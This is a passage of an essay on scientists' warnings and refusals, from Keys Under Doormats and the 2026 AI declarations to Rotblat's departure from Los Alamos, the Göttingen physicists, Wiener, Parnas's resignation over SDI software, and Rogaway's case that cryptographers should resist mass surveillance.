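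In July 2015 fifteen specialists, among them Whitfield Diffie, gave a more detailed technical warning in the report *Keys Under Doormats*. The director of the FBI and the British prime minister had been complaining that encryption kept the police from reading messages even with a warrant, and wanted companies to guarantee access. The specialists saw several problems with this demand.

- Many secure systems use a new key for each conversation and then delete it, so that somebody who steals a key later cannot read old messages. Companies that had to provide access would need to keep a way of recovering those messages.
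- Access for the police would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems contain more mistakes for attackers to exploit.
- Whoever held the keys would become a very attractive target, because one successful break-in could expose a huge number of people.
- If the United States and Britain could demand access, other governments would demand it too, including repressive ones.

The specialists asked the officials who wanted better access for the police to explain exactly how their system would work, so that others could look for flaws. The specialists did not claim to know how much crime the police could solve with that access. Several of them had raised similar objections in 1997, when the American government wanted copies of encryption keys stored for the police.

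More recent proposals try to avoid the problem with client-side scanning, in which a phone checks messages before it encrypts them. The European Union has been debating a law against child sexual abuse material that could require it. In September 2025, more than 500 researchers signed an open letter against the latest draft. They said that no existing detector was accurate enough to use on hundreds of millions of people, and that offenders could easily evade it. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in a thousand would flag a million for every billion sent. The researchers also said that scanning on the phone would defeat the purpose of encryption.

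Unlike the scientists of 1945, these researchers can publish their warnings while politicians are still debating, and anyone can check their reasoning. But because they have opposed one proposal after another for almost thirty years, officials can easily dismiss them as campaigners who would object to anything.

### Warnings about AI in 2026

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at the Vatican for a Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war. They included laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, as well as nuclear researchers, religious leaders, and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Karen Hallberg, secretary general of Pugwash, which helped to organise the assembly, compared the moment to the dawn of the nuclear age (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence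 and Nuclear War*, 2026). More than a dozen laureates signed the resulting Rome Declaration on 16 July (Diaz-Maurin, *AI for peace*, 2026).

The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), ends with a quotation from the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, but its demands are far more specific. The participants asked for:

- a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons, with humans always making the final decision to launch
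- a ban on letting AI systems improve themselves fully automatically unless people can monitor and stop them
- legal liability for AI developers whose models do not follow published principles
- shared checks that would allow countries and companies to slow down advanced AI development together
- negotiations to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed time, and meanwhile lower alert levels and more time for leaders to decide.

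Unlike the Manifesto, the Rome Declaration also makes demands of the people building the technology. Most of the laureates were not specialists in AI or nuclear weapons, so they lent the warning their fame more than any special knowledge of the danger. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point and said its value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

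Two weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a warning of their own, called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said that they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow AI progress.

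The signatories were warning about work they were still doing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they said that no company could realistically slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. That gives outsiders reason to be suspicious, since a company may gain from having its products described as dangerously powerful, or from rules it helped write.

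In September, forty-two mathematicians tried to answer this suspicion. All are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and they wrote to its president to express "extreme concern" about AI. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, notes that people often dismiss warnings about AI as company hype, and argues that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing.

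The mathematicians' independence makes them more credible about the speed of progress, which they have watched in their own subject. It lends less support to the claim that AI might threaten humanity, because the risk also depends on how companies train and control their models, which insiders know more about.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

A few days earlier Tao had joined a different protest, a declaration issued on 11 September 2026 by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Tao (2026) posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that it came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

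The medallists objected to companies using major problems as a benchmark for AI, though they did not dispute that AI could solve them. Mathematicians value a famous problem largely because the struggle to solve it produces new ideas, which other people then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. A company that rushes out one solution after another leaves out most of this work, and may also fail to credit the earlier research on which its solutions depend. The medallists feared that nobody would then develop the new ideas, and that other professions would soon face the same problem.

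More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September, but some mathematicians were unconvinced. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis, but in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) he rejected the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. For some mathematicians, including him, understanding is closer to being a means to solving problems, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

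Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two sharper criticisms. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand, and could do the same with proofs from machines. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought them naive to expect companies to share their goals. He wrote that universities had spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published, and that the medallists had wasted a chance to demand that this change.

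Doğan identified a real gap. The medallists said that mathematicians, companies and society must act urgently, but they did not say what any of them should do.

### Do these warnings go beyond the experts' expertise?

An obvious objection to all these warnings is that they mix science with politics. People who trust physicists about bombs and cryptographers about codes may also trust their opinions about diplomacy or policing, which do not deserve the same trust.

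The Franck Report gives this objection plenty of support. Franck and colleagues wrote that only a lack of trust, and not a lack of desire for agreement, could prevent a deal on nuclear weapons. That was a guess about Stalin, whom none of them knew. They showed prejudice in asserting that Russia and China valued human life less than Western countries did. They also doubted that the first bombs would make Japan give up. Japan surrendered within days of Nagasaki, though historians dispute how much the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August contributed. Their estimate of how soon another country could build a bomb, which drew on their own field, was much more accurate.

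The committee had anticipated the objection. Its members said they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" about policy, but were among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger. Like Szilard's argument from secrecy, this answer was good in June 1945 but weaker after Hiroshima, when diplomats and historians could join the debate. It does not help cryptographers much, because governments discuss encryption laws in public.

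Cryptographers answer instead that some questions that look political are partly technical. Whether the police should be able to read a suspect's messages is a political question, but it raises the technical question of whether anyone can build a backdoor that only the police can use. A politician who gets the technical question wrong may pass a law that cannot work as intended. *Keys Under Doormats* mostly keeps to technical questions. The 2014 letter goes further, stating that the value of mass surveillance against terrorism was unclear. Cryptography cannot establish this, although the government's own oversight board reached a similar conclusion about the telephone programme that month.

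Keeping politics out of scientific advice altogether would also be hard. An official who hears that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in four years will want to know what to do about it. The scientific panel had relied on political judgements as much as Franck's committee did. Governments that accept such judgements from scientists who agree with them cannot fairly object when other scientists offer them too.

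The duty to warn and advise does not entitle experts to present their political opinions as scientific results. The Manifesto came close to doing so when it relied on unnamed authorities. Franck's committee was more open and set out its estimates and reasons, so a reader could accept the physics and still reject the advice, as Compton did.

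## The view that scientists must refuse some work

Many of the atomic scientists kept their jobs while warning the public, but others have thought that some work is wrong to do at all, however much influence it brings. Their best-known example is Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in December 1944 because Germany was not going to have a bomb. Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that the physicists Max Born and Lise Meitner had earlier refused to work on the wartime project. Rotblat's case is more useful because he joined for a reason he thought good and left when it no longer applied.

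### Rotblat's account of why he left

Rotblat was working in Poland in early 1939 when he realised that a chain reaction could make a bomb. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he did not think scientists should work on weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples. That summer he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Wertenstein would not advise him but said he would not work on a bomb himself, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989.

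Germany's conquest of Poland led Rotblat, by then in Liverpool, to persuade himself that Britain needed a bomb so that it could threaten to retaliate if Hitler had one. He took the idea to James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Chadwick later led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project and brought Rotblat to Los Alamos in early 1944.

Rotblat had doubts as soon as he arrived. The Americans were putting enormous resources into the bomb and were still far from finishing it, so he thought Germany was unlikely to build one in the middle of a war. He stayed in case the Germans found a short cut.

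In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 at which General Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened the way for the invasion of Poland. But thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt "the sense of betrayal of an ally". He also sometimes talked with Niels Bohr about the arms race Bohr expected after the war.

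Towards the end of 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home. The head of security at Los Alamos then produced a thick file that made him out to be a spy. It described a plan to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting a young woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. He could show that the agents had made up conversations and dates, and the security chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of all his research notes and letters had disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never recovered it.

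Rotblat wondered why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. He gathered their reasons from conversations before he announced his decision and from others many years later. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, and these scientists thought they should join the debate about its use only after the test. Some were prepared to wait until Japan had surrendered, because the bomb might save American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people had a social conscience but were a minority. Most scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

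Waiting for the test proved a poor plan, because Hiroshima was bombed only three weeks later. Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat worked, later regretted staying. In the Oppenheimer documentary *The Day After Trinity*, he said he could not understand why he had not stopped when Germany was defeated, and that the idea was simply not in the air. The order to Rotblat may have contributed to this, since it kept the one man who had left from explaining his reasons to his colleagues.

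### Doubts about the account

For forty years, Rotblat said nothing in public about his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project, and he wrote the article only after an editor of the *Bulletin* pressed him. He warned readers that he had left out "all extraneous personal elements", which he said were not unimportant. Martin Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with parts of his account. Underwood still describes him as the only scientist to walk out of the project.

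*The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports a talk in which Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued that the British pushed Rotblat out of the project. Rotblat had turned down British citizenship because he meant to return to Poland, and Groves had made an exception to let him in. In late 1944, a group of French scientists in the Canadian part of the project wanted to visit Paris and see Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. Groves feared that they would spread secrets, and a diplomatic quarrel followed. Chadwick had reason to calm the Americans by removing all the non-British members of the British group.

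The dates suggest that this quarrel did not make Rotblat leave. Wellerstein says it came to a head in December 1944, but Rotblat remembered hearing Chadwick's news about Germany in October and telling Chadwick a few days later that he wanted to go. If Rotblat remembered correctly, the quarrel can only have made Chadwick readier to agree. But the October date rests on Rotblat's memory, and it is earlier than the discovery of the German papers in Strasbourg in November. When Sherwin questioned the date, Rotblat insisted he was sure, and said the intelligence services must have known something before they had direct evidence.

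Official papers may not settle the matter either. Rotblat and Chadwick had agreed to give a personal reason for his departure, so a 1944 document mentioning his wife would fit both versions. The reason was also partly true. Rotblat had left his wife, Tola, in Warsaw in August 1939 because she was too ill to travel, and she wrote her last letter to him that December. He learned in 1945 that she had not survived the war.

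Rotblat's story about Groves also changed slightly. In 1985 he wrote that Groves had called subduing the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, but in 1989 he remembered Groves calling it one of the purposes. The second version is easier to believe. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking over the project. His biographer, Stan Norris, found that Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March 1944, so the dinner could have happened. Norris also pointed out, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner. The news about Germany is more likely to have made him leave, and that is the reason Rotblat gave.

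In 2025 Brown wrote that the circumstances were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". Rotblat's break with nuclear physics was also slower than the 1985 extract suggests. Back in Liverpool, he helped revive Chadwick's department and plan a large particle accelerator. Chadwick wanted him to collate the data that British scientists brought home from the Manhattan Project. According to Brown's talk, he also taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. He decided to leave the field only after Hiroshima, and did not take up his post at a London medical college until 1950.

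If Underwood and Brown are right, Rotblat's case is much weaker evidence that conscience alone can make a scientist give up an important project. It is also a less fair standard for judging the people who stayed. Even on his own account, leaving was easier for him than for most. He reported to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, he had a laboratory to return to, and he had always intended to go back to Europe. A young American who resigned might have lost his exemption from the draft.

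However, his argument does not depend on his motives. He had joined to deter a German bomb, and if there was no German bomb, he and his colleagues needed another reason to continue. For many of them, the war with Japan was that reason, but they had to defend it separately.

Rotblat never rejected the case for starting work on the bomb. In Hiroshima in 1995 he apologised to the Japanese people as a scientist and said of the atomic bombs, "Their use was unjustified. Their making was necessary." Since he had left the project before anyone finished a bomb, he presumably meant that it was right to begin. In 1985 he had asked whether scientists had learned enough to avoid repeating their mistakes. He wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would not "behave in the same way, should a similar situation arise". He thought that people abandon their morals once a war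 begins, so what mattered was preventing the war. He is an awkward example for anyone who thinks scientists should never build weapons, because he accepted the argument for building first, although he took its limits more seriously than most of the people who used it.

### The eighteen physicists of Göttingen

Unlike Rotblat, who left a project he had been working on, eighteen West German scientists refused in April 1957 to do work they had not been offered. They included Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had discovered fission, and Max Born, who had signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Six of them, including Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, had been among the ten prisoners at Farm Hall in 1945.

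The dispute was about tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use against troops on a battlefield. The physicists feared that West Germany's new defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, wanted a national nuclear force. They wrote to him privately in November 1956 to say that none of them would help make such weapons and that they could not stay silent if the government went ahead. When Strauss met them in January, he shouted at them and threatened them with the law on treason, but he also told them that the government did not want a purely national nuclear force. Several of the physicists thought they had done enough. On 5 April 1957 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, told reporters that tactical nuclear weapons were merely a further development of artillery and that German troops needed them too.

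The physicists published their answer a week later. In the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they explained that a single tactical weapon had about the effect of the Hiroshima bomb, and that one H-bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable for a long time. They did not feel able to advise the great powers. But they thought a small country like West Germany would be safest if it gave up nuclear weapons of every kind, and they said none of them would take part in making, testing or using any. They wanted to continue working on peaceful nuclear energy.

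Adenauer replied that this was a statement about foreign and military policy and had nothing to do with science. But he faced an election in September and wanted to end the quarrel quickly. On 17 April he met five of the scientists, and the two sides issued a joint statement. The government declared that it would not produce nuclear weapons and therefore had no reason to ask German physicists for help.

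The physicists deserve some of the credit they often get for the fact that West Germany never produced nuclear weapons, because they made a German bomb much harder to propose. But Adenauer had already promised in the treaties of 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on West German territory. The physicists lost on the question that had provoked their declaration. In May 1957 the government secretly agreed to equip its forces with missiles and other carriers for American warheads. Adenauer's party won 50.2% of the vote that September. *Kampf dem Atomtod*, a German account of the protests against nuclear arms, describes a huge government propaganda campaign before parliament voted for nuclear arming in March 1958. By 1963 the army had short-range missiles that could carry only nuclear warheads. The physicists' refusal to work on nuclear weapons did not stop this, because the government did not need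 German physicists to use American warheads.

The signatories also had mixed motives. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, warns that anniversary speeches have turned them into selfless heroes. He mentions an earlier study that found they wanted to avoid being suspected again of helping with a German bomb, a real worry for the men from Farm Hall. Lorenz concludes that moral responsibility was one motive among many, including strategy and science policy, and that the declaration brought all eighteen fame. None of this makes their refusal wrong, but they faced little more than angry words from the government, so it is weaker evidence of what they would have done under pressure.

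### Bethe's appeal and Rotblat's oath

Hans Bethe, who had reluctantly worked on the H-bomb, asked other scientists to refuse such work. At 88, when he was one of the last surviving senior figures of the Manhattan Project, he wrote in *Letter from Nobel Laureate* that he was relieved nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945 and horrified that countries had built tens of thousands of them. Whether or not governments agreed to stop, he wrote, individual scientists could influence events "by withholding their skills". He called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from creating, developing, improving and manufacturing further nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones.

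The Federation of American Scientists released the letter at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima on 25 July 1995. According to its *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), the federation had never before, in its fifty years, called on scientists to stop work. Pugwash had previously considered making such a call and decided against it, but its council endorsed Bethe's. Several observers explained this reluctance by saying that scientists find it much easier to tell governments what to do than to tell colleagues, because a call to stop work implies that those who continue are doing wrong. Glenn Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee, and Robert Wilson signed the letter.

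Bethe did not want scientists to abandon nuclear weapons altogether. He told The Christian Science Monitor that August that the world could not go down to zero nuclear weapons because of "adventurous nations like Iraq and North Korea", but that 50 would be enough instead of 20,000. He was therefore appealing to scientists not to enlarge or improve the arsenal. He took a stricter position in a 1997 letter to President Clinton, extracts of which the Acronym Institute prints. He wrote that he would not fund even computer experiments or "creative thought" meant to produce new categories of nuclear weapons.

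His appeal did not end work on new weapons. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, with the help of many scientists who saw the work as a patriotic duty. An appeal to conscience persuades scientists who already have doubts, and a government can usually find others to do the work.

Rotblat wanted scientists to make a commitment before they had jobs to lose. At a Royal Society meeting in 1997, he proposed an equivalent of doctors' Hippocratic oath, according to Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath*. Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reported that scientists and administrators from around the world had contacted him about it. In an article for Physics World, he reasoned that doctors take an oath because they hold patients' lives in their hands, and that scientists now had a somewhat similar power over humanity. Students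 would take the oath when they graduated. Rotblat expected it to have at least "an important symbolic value", and hoped it would make young scientists think about wider issues.

He favoured a pledge written by the American student branch of Pugwash. In the wording quoted by the biologist Lewis Wolpert, those who take it promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment".

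The word "intended" lets almost anyone who works on a weapon as a deterrent take the pledge with a clear conscience. Rotblat could have taken it and then gone to Los Alamos, because in 1939 he wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one. A stricter pledge, never to work on weapons, would have stopped him from doing work he thought necessary. The comparison with doctors is also weaker than it looks, because a doctor normally has a particular patient to protect and can lose the right to practise for harming one, while physicists have no patient and need no licence. The pledge may still do some good by making students think about their future employers, which is roughly what Rotblat claimed for it.

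### Norbert Wiener's letter

An early refusal in computing, when it was barely a field, came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had spent part of the war on predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. His work became important in the theory of communication and control. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government, to help with a project on guided missiles. Wiener refused and published his reply.

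In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) accepted that scholars customarily share information with anyone who seriously wants it, but he thought the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so is not always innocent. In his view, the atomic scientists had ended up putting unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect no one at home. He concluded that he had to take responsibility for whom he told about his ideas, and he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

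Wiener admitted that the refusal would achieve nothing directly. The government owned the paper, and the company could get a copy from it with enough effort, so he could protest only "pro forma". He was glad that the paper was out of print because this let him raise the moral question in public. He sent the letter to other scientists so that they could decide for themselves what to do in a similar situation.

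Wiener was wrong that missiles could be used only against civilians. Armies and navies soon had guided missiles that shot down aircraft and hit ships. He also could not easily withhold the mathematics from missile designers without withholding it from everyone. The paper he refused to share was probably his 1942 report on predicting and filtering signals, which he published as a book in 1949. Engineers have since used its methods in all kinds of communication equipment. A scientist can refuse to join a weapons project much more easily than he can stop the project from using a general method.

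### Computer scientists and missile defence

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, made the most sweeping case for refusal in computing. He had fled Nazi Germany as a boy. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In his essay "Not Without Us" (1986), he argued that the arms race "cannot go on without us", because nobody could develop modern weapons without the willing, even enthusiastic, help of computer professionals.

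Weizenbaum thought that computer scientists chose words that hid the purpose of their work from themselves. They talked about systems that see, understand and decide, and so avoided asking what an army would do with a machine that could pick out objects in a picture. He wanted each of them to keep asking how their work would finally be used, and whether they would be content or ashamed to have contributed to it.

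Weizenbaum was right that weapons designers depended on computing. But his argument is about the whole profession and does not readily apply to one member, who may be easy to replace. It therefore works best as a call to organise.

In 1981 a group of computer scientists in Palo Alto, many of them from Xerox's research centre there, started meeting to discuss the danger that computer errors might set off a nuclear war. American warning systems had recently produced several false alarms. The group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which soon had chapters across the United States. It mostly published technical criticism and held public debates, especially about Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). It did not require members to give up military work. In 1987 it created an award named after Wiener and gave the first one to David Parnas.

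Parnas was an expert on software engineering who had worked for years on programs for the US Navy's aircraft, and he had no objection to military work as such. In 1985 he joined a panel that paid him $1,000 a day to advise the missile-defence programme on computing. He resigned within weeks, on 28 June, and sent short essays explaining why the software could not be made trustworthy.

- The software would have to recognise and track enemy warheads among decoys whose features its designers could not know in advance.
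- Engineers find many of the mistakes in large programs only when people use them, and nobody could test this one under realistic conditions before a nuclear war.
- A battle would be over too quickly for programmers to correct mistakes during it.

Parnas argued that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work, though he did not claim that it would certainly fail. The United States would therefore have to keep its own missiles, and the Soviet Union, which could not be sure that the system would fail, would probably build more. This meant that the system could not achieve Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

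The rest of the panel disagreed. That December, it reported that the software was feasible if the designers divided the system into parts that could work fairly independently. Parnas replied that the parts would still have to share information and that dividing a program does not remove its mistakes. No one has settled the argument by experiment, because the United States never built the shield Reagan described.

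Parnas also objected on professional grounds in a later article, "SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility". He believed that professionals are responsible for their actions even when an employer gives the orders, and must make sure they are solving the real problem. Some supporters of the programme privately admitted to him that it could not do what Reagan had promised, but argued that the money would pay for useful research. Parnas thought it dishonest to take public money for a purpose one did not believe in. Several thousand scientists and engineers, many of them physicists, signed a separate pledge to refuse funds from the programme.

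Unlike Rotblat, Parnas could publish his reasons at once, and other experts could check them without sharing his politics. Supporters of a missile shield had as much reason as opponents to care whether its software would work. But his refusal also applied to less work, because a technical objection lapses if somebody solves the problem, and it gives no reason to refuse to help build a weapon that works well.

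### Complicity and prevention

These scientists refused for two reasons, which they often mixed together. Some wanted to avoid complicity, or helping with something wrong even if it would happen anyway. Others thought that refusing would make harm less likely. Wiener relied mainly on the first reason, since he knew the company could get his paper elsewhere. Bethe relied on the second when he wrote that scientists could influence events by withholding their skills.

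A scientist who wants only to avoid complicity can leave quietly, as Rotblat did, but leaving may not prevent harm. Leo Szilard stayed in Chicago and collected signatures against using the bomb. Rotblat, back in Liverpool and sworn to silence, could not do the same, and Los Alamos had lost one of the few people there who might have started an argument about the project. Refusal prevents harm mainly when the refusers have rare skills, act together or explain themselves in public.

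Critics of the first reason say that it lets scientists avoid personal guilt while other people suffer the consequences. This charge has considerable force in the case of the wartime project. Born and Meitner could refuse to work on the bomb knowing that others would not. If every physicist in Britain and the United States had refused, and the German project had gone better, Hitler might have been the only leader with nuclear weapons. Most of the people who suffered would not have been physicists. Rotblat, who had family in occupied Poland, put aside his scruples for this reason.

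He also told the National Security Archive's interviewer that making weapons of mass destruction was against the spirit of science, and that if anyone had to do it, it should be "some military engineers". This is less convincing, because engineers should not do the work either if it is wrong, and scientists have no obvious right to leave it to someone else if it is necessary.

Defenders of refusal reply that the charge of vanity mistakes what the refuser cares about. A doctor who refuses to help torture a prisoner is usually thinking about the prisoner. They add that if people must always do whatever leads to the least harm, anyone can be made to do almost anything by a threat of something worse. This is a good reply when the work wrongs somebody, as helping to bomb a city might. It is less persuasive when the work might protect people from a worse attack, because the refuser then owes something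 to those who lose that protection.

Rotblat's departure does fairly well on this test. By December 1944 nobody needed protection from a German bomb. The people his refusal might have harmed were those a quicker victory over Japan would have saved. He later argued that Japan had been near surrender and that forecasts of American casualties had been too high, but he could not have known either when he left. Still, he had not joined to end the war with Japan, and his departure almost certainly did not delay the bomb.

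The Göttingen physicists are more open to criticism, because they benefited from the kind of work they refused to do. They admitted that fear of the H-bomb was helping to keep the peace and to protect freedom in part of the world. Their own country was in that part, and depended on American weapons that American scientists had made. They answered that deterrence could not be relied on for ever, and that German nuclear weapons would invite attack without making anyone safer. If they were right, their refusal spared other people a danger rather than leaving them to bear it. But their answer is a claim about military strategy, and their refusal could not show that it was true.

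Bethe largely avoided the problem because he thought some nuclear weapons were still necessary. His appeal did not ask scientists to abandon them, so a physicist could follow it and still maintain old warheads.

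## Rogaway's case that cryptographers must change what they study

Phillip Rogaway asked cryptographers to choose research problems for their effect on society and, above all, to make mass surveillance harder. He made this case in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, an essay he wrote to accompany his invited lecture at a cryptography conference in Auckland on 2 December 2015.

Rogaway was criticising a field in which he had done very well. He had worked on encryption for nearly 25 years, and the standard for protecting web connections now relies on a kind of encryption he helped to define. In *Oral History Interview with Phillip Rogaway* (Con Diaz, 2024), he recalls reading for about a year before he started the essay, then writing every day for six months. He sometimes said he was writing it with his blood, because he found the work so draining.

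### Implicit and overt politics

Rogaway opens with the press conference at which Russell released the Manifesto, to remind his audience of two ways scientists act politically. In what he calls implicit politics, scientists change who has power as a by-product of technical work, as someone who designs a bomb does even if they never sign a petition. In overt politics, they act as citizens or campaigners, as Russell did when he collected signatures.

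Rogaway aims the distinction at cryptographers who think they are neutral because they stay out of public arguments. They avoid overt politics, but they still shift power if their methods help some people keep secrets and leave others exposed.

Rogaway gives Rotblat as his example and says Rotblat's life's work would have been political even if he had never campaigned. That claim fits Teller or Bethe better, since Rotblat spent most of his career in medical physics. The Manifesto is a good example of overt politics, but it supports only half of Rogaway's case because its signatories did not ask anyone to change their research.

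### Where the duty comes from

The fact that scientific work has political effects does not by itself make scientists responsible for them, so Rogaway also relies on what he calls the ethic of responsibility. This is the norm that scientists and engineers should choose work that serves society, or at least avoid work that harms people or the environment. He defends it on the grounds that technical work changes society, that the change can be good or bad, and that the work is so hard for outsiders to follow that public debate needs the people who do it.

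Rogaway traces the norm to three historical experiences, including that of the atomic scientists, some of whom became famous after the war and used their fame to oppose new weapons. He thinks physicists still carry on this tradition. In 2011, police at his university, the University of California, Davis, pepper-sprayed seated student protesters. He says the physics department was the only one outside the humanities to condemn the chancellor or call for her resignation. One department's statement is weak evidence for a tradition going back to Los Alamos.

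Another was the Nuremberg trials, where the judges rejected the defence of having followed orders. Rogaway emphasises the trial of 23 doctors, scientists and officials for experiments on prisoners. The trial of the Nazi leaders came first, although Rogaway writes that the Nuremberg trials began with the doctors' case, which his own lecture slides date to 1946–47. He also cites the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which many volunteers obeyed a scientist who urged them to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks.

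His last source is the environmental movement, especially Rachel Carson's 1962 book *Silent Spring*, about the damage done by pesticides. Pesticides may be a closer precedent for cryptographers than the bomb, because the chemical companies Carson criticised killed songbirds unintentionally, and the harm built up through ordinary business. Rogaway describes surveillance similarly. In *The Moral Failure of Computer Scientists* (Waddell, 2015), an interview for The Atlantic, he contrasted the visible horror of a mushroom cloud with "the slow forfeiture of democracy".

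By the 1980s, professional organisations had written the norm into their rules. An American engineers' society put public safety and welfare first in its 1964 code. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main cryptography conferences, has promised since its early days to serve the public welfare. Rogaway also lists the Pugwash conferences. He dates their start to 1955, the year of the Manifesto, but the first conference met in July 1957.

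### Why few scientists act on it

Rogaway thinks most scientists accepted this ethic in speeches but ignored it at work. American companies never had trouble recruiting hundreds of thousands of scientists and engineers to build weapons. His own students almost never asked whether a job was worth doing. When he searched online for advice on choosing between job offers, none of the top five websites mentioned ethics. An applicant to his department whose data-mining research had a great deal of military funding told him she felt no social responsibility and was "a body without a soul".

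Most of these are anecdotes, though the point about weapons companies is hard to dispute. Rogaway's explanation is more debatable. He mainly blames extreme technological optimism, the belief that new technology reliably makes life better. On this view, scientists need only do their work well. His example is Silvio Micali, who ended a prize speech in June 2013 with the words "Long live computer science!", about a week after the first Snowden story appeared.

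But an optimist can still see that some projects do more good than others. In *Contextualizing Cryptography*, Seny Kamara, a cryptographer at Brown University, offers an explanation that does not depend on anyone's view of progress. He distinguishes three reasons for doing research: to solve hard problems, to understand something, and to change the world. He argues that computer science mostly rewards the first. Students who arrive with other aims study the papers accepted at top conferences, conclude that "real" research looks like that, and gradually change their aims without ever discussing it.

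Rogaway's career fits Kamara's account fairly well. He told Con Diaz that he had ruled out cryptography when he left college because it was too close to military and commercial interests. He took it up at MIT because he liked working with Micali, who became his mentor. Micali drew his problems from philosophical questions about privacy and proof, which seemed to have nothing to do with governments or companies. Rogaway admitted that "rationalization can get you anywhere you want to be".

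### A duty that belongs to a profession

Rogaway argues that people have moral duties as members of a profession as well as personal ones, and that avoiding harm is not enough to meet them. He calls cryptographers "twice culpable" for mass surveillance because their wider field, computer science, built the technology behind it, and because they have made too little use of cryptographic methods that could limit it.

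Rogaway criticizes the field rather than any particular researcher. He writes that people should work on what they think most valuable, but that if a whole field treats social usefulness as unimportant, the field has failed. A single theorist can spend a career on an abstract puzzle without doing harm, but if all cryptographers did, nobody would work on private email.

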